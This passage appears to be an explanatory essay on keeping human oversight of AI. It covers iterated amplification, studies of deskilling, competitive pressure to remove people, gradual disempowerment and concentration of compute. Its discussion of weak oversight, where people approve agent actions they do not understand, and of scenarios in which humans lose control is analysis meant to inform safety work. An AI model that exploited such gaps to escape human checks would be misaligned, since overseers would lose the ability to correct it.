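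Someone with perfect control of a powerful computer may still use it for something terrible. Vinge doubted that extreme intelligence amplification would be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but he thought it could also happen gradually.

AI research may become hard to check. AISI warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure new models' capabilities and test safeguards for them. Even experts with access to a company's data may disagree about the warning signs. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

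Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. The oversight measure matters most for control and is probably the hardest to get right, because a person can approve every action an agent takes without understanding any of them.

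### Training a machine to match an assisted person

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to train AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. Their paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called it iterated amplification. It works like this:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a weak AI model, and combines the answers.
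2. The developers train the model to give the combined answer by itself.
3. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model, starting from a harder question.

At first, the model might only be able to answer questions such as how much pressure a seal can withstand. An engineer could design a pump by asking it dozens of such questions. Once the model had learned to design whole pumps, the engineer could use copies of it to design a pumping station. The engineer would only have to judge how the station's parts fit together, so nobody would have to judge the whole station at once.

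In this plan, the joint entity is the teacher. Each new model learns to do alone what the person and the previous model could do together, and the person then uses the new model to get ahead again. If the training succeeds, the final model can work without the person. Control then depends on whether that model has learned to make the choices the person would have made with its help.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program split up the questions in place of a person. The models learned to solve the tasks without seeing the correct answers to the hard questions. This showed that the process could work when somebody already knows a good way to divide the task. In open-ended work, finding a good way to do this is the difficult part, and Xu and colleagues' model failed at it when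 dividing the conversation about gardening.

Errors could also build up. If each round of training preserved 98 per cent of what the person cared about, ten rounds would preserve only about 82 per cent. Since 2018, developers have mostly trained their leading models in other ways, such as by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass automatic tests. But many still hope to use AI to help people check other AI's work.

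### Loss of skill

People need skill to check a computer's work, and they may lose it if the computer does the work for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of those examined without it in the three months afterwards.

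That is a worrying fall for experienced doctors in such a short time. But nobody assigned the patients at random, so the later ones may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. If the doctors did get worse, they lost the skill they need to notice when the AI misses something.

Randomised experiments give better evidence about cause, though most have involved people learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

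*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found a similar difference among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in maths practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. How people use AI therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it.

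People can also become dependent on a tool without losing any skill. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation of why one of its studies had become unreliable. A growing number of software developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put others off.

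The computer's share also increases when the person loses skill. Suppose a person's score alone falls from 40 to 30 while the pair still scores 85. Removing the computer would then lower the score by 55 points instead of 45, although the computer is no better than before. This may not matter if nobody needs the lost skill, as with long division for most people who own a calculator. It's more serious if the computer can fail in ways that only a skilled person would notice.

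### Pressure to leave the person out

Faster hardware gives firms a stronger incentive to remove people, even when those people are good at checking. In the ten-hour pump task, a firm that cut out the engineer's two hours would finish 1.25 times as fast. With a computer a hundred times faster, the computer's eight hours would shrink to about five minutes, and cutting out the engineer's two hours would let the firm finish 26 times as fast.

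Vinge argued in 1993 that automation gave such a competitive advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into a superhuman machine, arguing that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version.

Competition doesn't always work this way. Customers won't keep buying pumps that nobody can clean, so a firm that removes the engineer before the automation point may lose more than it gains. The law may require hospitals and courts to keep a person involved. Correspondence chess has kept its human players because the events are for people, even though the players now seem to add very little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to slow the development of the most advanced AI. If companies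 or governments managed this, Vinge would have been wrong to think the race couldn't be stopped.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. They point out that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people who are treated badly can withhold their labour, money or military service. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that bargaining power. People who no longer worked could still vote, but companies might use their greater wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which could weaken people's position further.

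The argument applies even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Each firm can have good reasons to replace a few more people, even though few owners would choose the overall result.

One objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, but they own property, vote in large numbers and get governments to protect their pensions. People with loyal AI advisers might notice the danger and organise against it more easily than people can today. Another objection is that the argument holds only if nobody stops a slow process that everybody can see.

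Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a society that still depends on working people, including their own children. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because their governments can get money without taxing many workers. Some give their citizens very little say. Norway is still a healthy democracy, but it already was one when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of some of citizens' bargaining power, but would be much harder to build afterwards. Even the Norwegian state still needs people to run it.

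### Who owns the compute

If a joint entity's capability depends on compute, the people with the most compute will have the most capable partners. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than building machines that think on their own, but he feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He wrote that evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. Max More expected superintelligence to spread quickly if it came from joining people to machines. He thought one superintelligence, or even a few, would make little difference among billions of augmented people.

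Nearly half the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey used AI every day, so the tools have spread quickly, at least in that profession. Compute is much less evenly divided. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on the company's own research and less than a third on serving all its customers. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies have stronger models than they release and use "like 10,000x more compute" than the public, though this figure is only an offhand estimate.

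Unequal compute matters most when the winner takes everything. Suppose one engineer can generate 100 random pump designs and a large company, with 10,000 times the compute, can generate a million. If quality follows a bell curve, the engineer's best design will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the company's about 4.9. The engineer still has a very good pump, but if they are competing for a single contract and the best design wins, the engineer has only about one chance in 10,000.

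In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper, the researcher Anders Sandberg argued that differences between groups will grow if technology advances faster than it spreads. If the leaders' capability doubles every year and everyone else gets the same technology two years later, the leaders stay four times ahead. If their capability doubles every six months, the same delay puts them 16 times ahead. A faster pace like the one METR estimated at Anthropic could therefore widen the gap even if companies released their models as promptly as before.

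Anybody with enough money can rent compute without owning a data centre. Losers can copy software fairly cheaply, as Vinge expected them to copy the winners' tricks, but they can't copy the machines it runs on. This dependence on hardware could also make the leaders easier to regulate, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Tadepalli says that if research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the case for limiting that compute is stronger. Such a limit could slow the leaders and give others time to catch up, but it could also protect companies that already have the best models.
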